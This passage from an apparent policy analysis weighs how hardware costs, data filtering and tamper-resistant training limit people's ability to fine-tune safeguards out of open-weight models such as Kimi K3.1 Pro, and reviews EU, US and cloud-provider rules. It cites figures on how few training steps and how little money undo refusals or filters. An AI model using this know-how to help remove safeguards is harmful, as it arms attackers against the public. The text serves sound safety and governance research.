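An adapter is also much easier to share than the full model. The rank-1 adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro in the earlier calculation has 1.6 billion parameters, or about 3.2 GB at 16 bits. It would download in just over four minutes on a 100-megabit-per-second home connection, while the full model would take about 35 hours.

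Websites that host models can remove harmful versions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier for many casual users, because copies become hard to find. Removal does less to stop determined users, who can get the files from someone who saved them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first LLaMA model, which Meta tried to restrict to approved users in 2023, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce once the weights are circulating.

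Everyone who receives a modified model still has to run it. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro takes nearly as much memory as training an adapter for it, so sharing a modified version saves recipients the work and skill of modifying it but barely reduces the hardware they need. They could run the model from an SSD at one token every few seconds, rent GPUs, or ask a host to load the modified version, which the host could refuse to do.

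Many open image generators run on a phone or a laptop, so this last obstacle doesn't apply to them. Kapoor and colleagues found that people had used open image models to make large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Once someone had published a version adapted to this purpose, people with no expertise could use it. Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop the spread of the general models, but think action against the adapted versions is feasible and justified.

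The hardware needed to run a modified model therefore affects its spread more than the hardware needed to train it. The relevant forecast is when consumer hardware will be able to run the model, with a low minimum speed if the person wants only a few answers.

### When a smaller model is enough

The hardware limit applies only to the largest models. An RTX 5090 can already fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model, and its owner needs no provider's permission. The limit protects against a harmful task only if models of that size cannot do it.

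On narrow tasks, training can make up for a large difference in model size. Thinking Machines Lab's customers report several examples on the service's website. The search company Exa trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions that require combining facts from several sources. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 83.9%, compared with 77.4% for a Qwen3 model almost 60 times as large that had not been trained for the task. Both models had the same search tools. The trained model would take up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter, small enough for almost any computer.

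These are a vendor's chosen successes, and one of them shows the limits of training. AfterQuery, which sells training data, raised gpt-oss-20b's score on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.1% to 17.0%. Mozilla gives Kimi K3 a score of 88.3% on version 2.1 of the test. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, because the test versions differ and Kimi K3 is almost a year newer. But even after a fivefold improvement, the small model was still far from useful for this kind of work.

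In general ability, models that fit on a gaming card have trailed the closed frontier by six to twelve months, and the best open models of any size have trailed it by about four. Home fine-tuning at a given level of ability therefore becomes possible roughly two to eight months after the first open release at that level, because the best open models are too large for home hardware. The delay could be longer for work that requires a lot of stored knowledge or many hours without supervision, where small models are weakest.

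For a particular ability, hardware will probably stop being a barrier within about a year, unless small models turn out to be bad at it. That is much shorter than the wait for Kimi K3.1 Pro itself.

### What the limit still does

Renting sixteen H200s at $4.59 an hour each costs about $1,760 for a day but about $640,000 for a year. Anyone who wants to run a modified Kimi K3.1 Pro continuously, for themselves alone, therefore has to spend roughly what the GPUs cost to buy. Complete privacy requires owning the machine. These costs fall on legitimate users too. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common complaint about open models was the cost of infrastructure and computing, although only 27% named it.

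Using a model at scale also costs money. Fireworks charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so a reasoning answer of 20,000 tokens costs 30 cents and a million such answers cost $300,000. That would be a significant expense for a fraud operation that depends on millions of long answers, but someone who needs only ten would pay $3.

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if models owe more of their performance to long reasoning, open models become somewhat less useful and somewhat less dangerous, because each user still has to pay for the computing power. The main exception is a person who wants only a few very good answers, for instance about a chemical or biological weapon, and can spend heavily on each one. For that person, longer reasoning increases the number of models that are good enough.

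Leicht's *The Politics of Inference Scaling* puts more weight on the reassuring effect of expensive inference. The people in most misuse scenarios, such as extortionists, have few resources, so the expense should keep some of them out in the short term. This seems right for crimes that are profitable only in volume, but less convincing for the rare attacker who needs little computing and doesn't expect to make money.

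There is also disagreement about how long such a cost barrier lasts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues, in reply to a later piece by Ord, that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. Mozilla's figures support this over the long run. The price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or roughly threefold each year. But in August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase Mozilla recorded for an open model.

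When hardware is scarce, modifying a model is also more likely to leave records. Someone who rents sixteen GPUs has an account, a payment method and a history of use, while someone who fine-tunes a small model at home leaves no record with anyone. A hosted service may also hold the training data. Thinking Machines Lab's terms allow it to disclose confidential material when a law or court order requires it. Such records help investigators only if the company kept them and can connect them to a real person, and they don't cover anything that happens after a download. Governments and providers lose even these limited records when the same work moves to private machines.

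### Is the delay useful?

Some of the strongest supporters of open models are glad that they lag behind closed ones. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls it "a total blessing" that open models reproduce a closed lab's capabilities only after 6 to 18 months. Lambert guesses that an open model as capable as Mythos would have 8 trillion parameters, and estimates that running it would take around a hundred H100s and $10,000 a day. Lambert concludes that far fewer people could run such a model than download it, and that it would give better tools to the best attackers but not to "every teenager connected to the internet".

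Lambert offers these numbers only as rough illustrations, and they are for a service in continuous use. Many small organisations could afford a day or two at that price. The 6 to 18 months may also be optimistic, because Epoch AI's measured lag in cybersecurity, the field Lambert is writing about, is at the short end of that range, and the general lag is shorter still. Lambert accepts that dangerous hacking ability might make it hard to justify releasing text models above some threshold, but asks for better measurement of that ability before anyone restricts open models in general.

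Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* takes a neutral position on open weights, and its case for waiting to campaign for a ban doesn't depend on hardware. It acknowledges that anyone in the world can download a model and retrain it to hack. But if closed models stay about six months ahead, their developers have that long to discover a danger and prepare for it. The essay predicts that governments will react quickly to the first serious incident, and that campaigning for a ban before then would fail. The best counterargument, according to the essay, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so AI might make attacks vastly more deadly before a smaller attack serves as a warning.

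Those who think hardware scarcity has little effect argue mainly that a release cannot be undone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point without distinguishing models by size. A delay helps only if someone uses the time, for instance to repair software that a new model could attack. Otherwise, the same weights will still be available when the hardware gets cheaper.

Other advocates of open models think the debate asks too much of safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to treating them as "silver bullets" and points to other defences, such as cybersecurity firms that close vulnerabilities and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. These work regardless of which model an attacker used or where it ran. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes a July 2026 open letter, signed by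 235 companies including NVIDIA and Amazon, which argues that closed models aren't inherently safe because people can breach or misuse them too. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that benefit from open models, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The two camps are partly talking about different people. Expensive hardware hinders careless or merely curious people, and anyone who needs to work at high volume, more than it hinders a patient group with a few thousand dollars and a specific aim.

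### Measuring the added risk

Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to make such disagreements more precise. They ask about marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to the risk that already exists from closed models, search engines and other technology. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
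3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied it to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though this did not mean they were wrong. The researchers themselves judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for non-consensual sexual images.

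The assessment of software vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and needs updating. At the time, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models in this way, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have since become far better at hacking. The framework allows for such changes, because its last step requires the analyst to state assumptions about future capabilities and the falling cost of running models.

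Suppose a modified Kimi K3.1 Pro could help with some harmful task. If a 27-billion-parameter model can already help just as much, Kimi's size offers no protection. If only the largest models can help, its size limits the number of attackers until smaller models catch up or hardware gets cheaper. If a closed model would give the same help to anyone who rephrased the request, the open release adds little risk in either case. A claim that hardware requirements make a release safe therefore needs evidence about all three cases.

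The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that each release can look acceptable next to the one before it while the total risk keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raised some risk by 7%, the risk would roughly double. Even a release that is hard to run today becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Kapoor and colleagues also state that their framework doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits and cannot account for threats that nobody has thought of. Leaving out the benefits matters for the hardware argument because the cost that keeps out attackers also keeps out the researchers, small firms and private users who have the most to gain from open weights.

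The table shows which limit matters most to different actors who want to fine-tune and use a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Actor | Practical access | Limit that binds |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a gaming card | Hosted fine-tuning, or an adapter that someone else has shared; at home, only much smaller models | Memory, for private use; skill and the host's checks otherwise |
| Small group with a few thousand dollars | Sixteen rented GPUs for a day or two | The cost of continuous use, and the records that providers keep |
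| Company | Rented or purchased GPUs for as long as it needs them | Law, licences and reputation, and the supply of GPUs during a shortage |
| State | Its own data centres, with no outside provider | What the model can do; for some states, sanctions and export controls on chips |

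## Safeguards and rules that rely on the cost of modification

If a few thousand dollars' worth of rented GPUs is enough to modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, the price of home hardware does little to protect its safeguards. Some developers therefore try to build models that take more training to modify. Some regulators also set a compute threshold above which a modification has legal consequences.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

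Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, and a short fine-tuning run can make it answer again. If the developer instead removes dangerous material from the training text, the model never learns it, and anyone who wants the missing ability has to teach it to the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents on areas of biology that someone could misuse. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of all documents. A milder version had a small model check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

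The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and no better than chance on one of the two tests of the removed biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models resisted relearning the biology throughout the 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid the best rival safeguard. A law firm that fine-tuned a filtered model on its contracts would therefore be unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

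A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with documents supplied in the prompt. Filtering works better for removing facts than for preventing behaviour such as abusive language, which requires no specialised knowledge. The models tested were small by current standards, and the tests used multiple-choice questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

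O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot, since anyone equipped to run a hundred can run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing this filter at under $100 for someone who already has suitable data. Getting that data may be the bigger obstacle. The research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a training set of real dangerous material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

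The source of the resistance is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resistance comes from how the model happens to represent what it has learned, and that the absence of information alone cannot guarantee slow recovery.

### Does filtering work better in larger models?

Several experiments suggest that it does. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30 instead of 7,000. Both factors grew with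 model size, but they measure how much the filter weakens a model, not how hard the filter is to undo.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the second quantity. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning the model needed to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

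| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering plus suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The combined method barely changed the models' predictions of other text. But a gaming card would process even two million tokens in less than three minutes at this model size, assuming the RTX 4090 speed used in the earlier training estimates.

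These token counts are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two studies define recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi consider a model recovered when it predicts medical text as well as the unfiltered one, and a model can get better at this by learning the style of medical writing before it learns many facts. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether the model can answer questions. Forecasters should use question-answering results where possible.

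Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models with up to 3 billion parameters. Undoing the filter cost more as the models grew, but never more than about $80 of GPU time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than 900 times as large as their largest model, so extending any of these trends to it would be a guess.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has tried a version of this on a frontier-scale model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training. *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (InternetUA, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the company cut this material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises.

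On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the released model failed twice as often. But Kimi K3, released three months earlier, had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

Removing hacking skill is probably harder than removing knowledge of a branch of biology, because hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The company's Kimi blog also describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts could affect only what the new training added.

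Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. It reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another open model, scores 85.7% on the test. K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score without the cuts but falls below it with them, so an attacker choosing a model by this test would pick DeepSeek's. By the marginal-risk standard, then, the cuts made a difference. However, the scores are for the models as released and don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points.

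The cuts also disadvantage defenders. InternetUA reports Moonshot's view that open models can improve security by letting more organisations test their own software, but a model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful for this testing.

### Training a model to resist later changes

The other approach leaves the training text alone and makes the finished model harder to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed an early and influential version for language models. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

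1. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model for a number of steps.
2. Measure how much of the unwanted ability the attack has recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Check the model's performance on harmless text and correct any drift.

In a first attempt, the model resisted only the first few steps of each simulated attack. The researchers changed what they measured in the second stage, and the resistance then lasted for the whole simulated attack. They tested the resulting model against up to 26 kinds of attack and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

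O'Brien and colleagues cite two later independent evaluations in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks. They left the method out of their own comparison for these reasons and because it takes a lot of computing power.

*TamperBench* (2026) points out that researchers in this field use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. It proposes a common set of tests and applies nine attacks to 21 open models. Until developers report results on a shared test, forecasters should treat published resistance figures as optimistic, because each covers only the attacks the testers thought to try.

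### How a resistant safeguard changes a forecast

Both approaches increase the amount of training needed to undo a safeguard, but neither makes the model larger, so the memory needed for fine-tuning hardly changes. A forecaster can keep the memory dates as they are and multiply the training time by

delay factor = tokens needed with the safeguard ÷ tokens needed without it

Suppose an ordinary safeguard fails after 300 steps. In the *Deep Ignorance* set-up, each step covers about 33,000 tokens, so 300 steps cover roughly 10 million tokens, the same number as in the law firm's contracts. If a filter lasts for 305 million tokens, the delay factor is about 30. The table applies this factor to the earlier speed estimates.

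| Hardware for adapter training | 10 million tokens | 305 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model, one gaming card with 32 GB | 4.8 hours | 6 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, home-built machine with enough system memory | 8 days | 8 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, sixteen rented H200s | half an hour | 15 hours |

If a safeguard made fine-tuning take 30 times as long, a hobbyist with a gaming card would have to wait six days instead of an afternoon. If it multiplied the memory requirement by 30, the job would no longer fit on the card, and the hobbyist would have to wait about 36 years for a suitable one, assuming card memory grows at 10% a year.

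For the same reason, forecasters should not convert extra training time into years of hardware progress. The speed of flagship gaming cards grew about 32% a year from 2017 to 2025. At that rate, a card that could process 305 million tokens in 4.8 hours is about 12 years away, but today's card can process them in a week, so people would use it instead of waiting.

The factor of 30 is only a rough estimate. If suppression during training added another factor of 20, as it did in the largest DETER model, the job would take four months on the gaming card. It would take nearly two weeks on sixteen rented GPUs and cost about $22,000. The run would use six billion tokens, and finding enough good text for it could be impossible. The 305 million tokens used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack came from two passes through a dataset of only about 150 million.

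The forecast should list the cost of data separately because it does not fall as hardware improves. At tens of thousands of dollars, it would be hundreds of times the computing cost that Maiwald and colleagues estimated. But only one person has to pay it if that person shares the dataset or the finished adapter.

### The European Union's line at one third

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to meet certain duties, such as documenting how a model was trained. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

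A modifier who can't find out the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Adapter training falls far below either number. Training an adapter for Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about six operations per active parameter for each token:

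6 × 104 billion × 10 million tokens = 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

If Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a systemic-risk model, which is likely at its size, this much compute is about 1/530,000 of the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would have to train on more than five trillion tokens, which would take the sixteen rented H200s about 30 years.

Removing even a strong filter would not trigger the one-third rule. The fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, about 600 times less than the one-third threshold. A safeguard would have to be hundreds of times as resistant as that filter for its removal to trigger the rule.

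This threshold is a poor way to detect dangerous modifications, but the Commission designed it to decide who has to write documentation. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of safeguards would also turn thousands of hobbyists and small firms into providers when they only wanted to change a model's tone. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present.

A similar rule in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. That operations threshold is nearly five million times the compute used in the adapter run above.

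Regulators could instead judge a modification by its effects, such as whether the model still refuses certain requests. This would catch cheap modifications, but only if someone tested the modified model, and people who remove safeguards on purpose are unlikely to submit it for testing.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Most people who want to fine-tune a very large model have to rent hardware, so some proposals would require the companies that rent it out to check their customers, as banks do. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme for customers who buy computing power above a threshold that the government would set and adjust. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

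Both proposals were mainly aimed at people who train new frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 prompted the reporting part of the Commerce proposal and set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The adapter run for Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about one 16-millionth of that threshold. If the government lowered the threshold enough to include such runs, cloud companies would have to report a very large number of ordinary customers.

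A provider could verify the identity of everyone who rents a machine large enough to hold a frontier-scale model, whatever they use it for, so identity checks don't need a computing threshold. The checks would discourage some people and help investigators after an incident, but the provider still wouldn't know which model a customer was modifying or why. The rule would also have to apply in several countries, because a customer can rent from a foreign provider.

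*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Rented computing power is a plausible chokepoint for the largest models, but a much less useful one for a 27-billion-parameter model, which people can fine-tune at home.

### The American debate over open weights

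Governments could also restrict the models themselves. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 put President Trump under pressure to respond to the success of Chinese models. White House officials said Moonshot had built K3 by distillation, which means training it on the answers of another model, in this case Anthropic's most powerful one.

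Officials considered measures short of a ban, including regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios. The Commerce Department had also looked into putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

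According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the department had not done so by mid-October. Zhou describes a combination of technical defences against distillation, procurement bans and support for American open models. The US pre-release safety review of new models doesn't cover open-weight models, as クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026) pointed out in August.

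A broader restriction would face legal and practical problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include speech protections either way. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could implement a ban. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather the United States develop its own safer open models so that users don't depend on Chinese ones.

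InternetUA reports that China, too, has drafted restrictions. Its export controls, in draft as of October 2026, would ban exporting technology for generating malicious software with AI and limit exports of tools that find software flaws automatically.

These measures would leave existing copies in place, but they could make forecasts for home hardware more important. If American hosting companies had to drop Kimi K3.1 Pro, fewer users could rent access to it, and more would depend on what they could run themselves. Such a rule would mostly affect law-abiding users, since a determined attacker could still rent general-purpose GPUs and load a saved copy.

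### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that preventing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities is the wrong goal. The first model with a new capability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls so fast that stopping its spread would require increasingly intrusive controls. Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer" and proposes using it to strengthen society's defences instead. In cybersecurity, for example, companies could use the newest models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similarly capable models.

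The measured lags give a rough estimate of how long this buffer lasts. Open models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months. Comparable models that fit on a gaming card follow roughly two to eight months later, and those that fit on a 12 GB card about six months after that.

| Who gains access to a new hacking ability | Time after the first closed model has it |
|---|---|
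| People who can rent a large server | 4–7 months |
| Owners of a 32 GB gaming card | 6–15 months |
| Owners of a 12 GB card | 12–21 months |

The last two rows assume that small models catch up in hacking as quickly as they do in general ability, which nobody has measured.

The first row matters most for small groups that can afford to rent, and the later rows matter most for crimes that many people with little money might try.

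Safeguards lengthen the buffer only slightly. On Moonshot's test, the uncut version of K3.1 Pro gained 57 points over K3 in about three months. At that pace, the 9.5 points removed by the cuts equal about two weeks of progress, although points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain. A filter's effect also lasts only until another developer publishes an equally capable unfiltered model.

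One objection to relying on the buffer is that nobody knows its length in advance. The buffer starts when a closed model gains an ability, but defenders can act only once someone notices it. If testers took two months to recognise a new hacking skill, defenders would lose half of a four-month buffer. Testing before release helps because the developer learns of the ability before the public lag begins.

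The buffer could also disappear suddenly for an attacker who stole the weights of a closed model. Distillation may already be shortening the buffer, if the White House's claim about Kimi K3 is right. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October, including limits on editing a conversation's history. These could lengthen the buffer if they work.

The most serious objection is that some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks, but a hospital or water utility may run old equipment for years before replacing it. Vaccines and better ventilation also take years. A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to repair widely used software if its maintainers get early access to the new models. Governments would have to start building slower defences before any model had the relevant ability, using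 forecasts of what the next models will be able to do.
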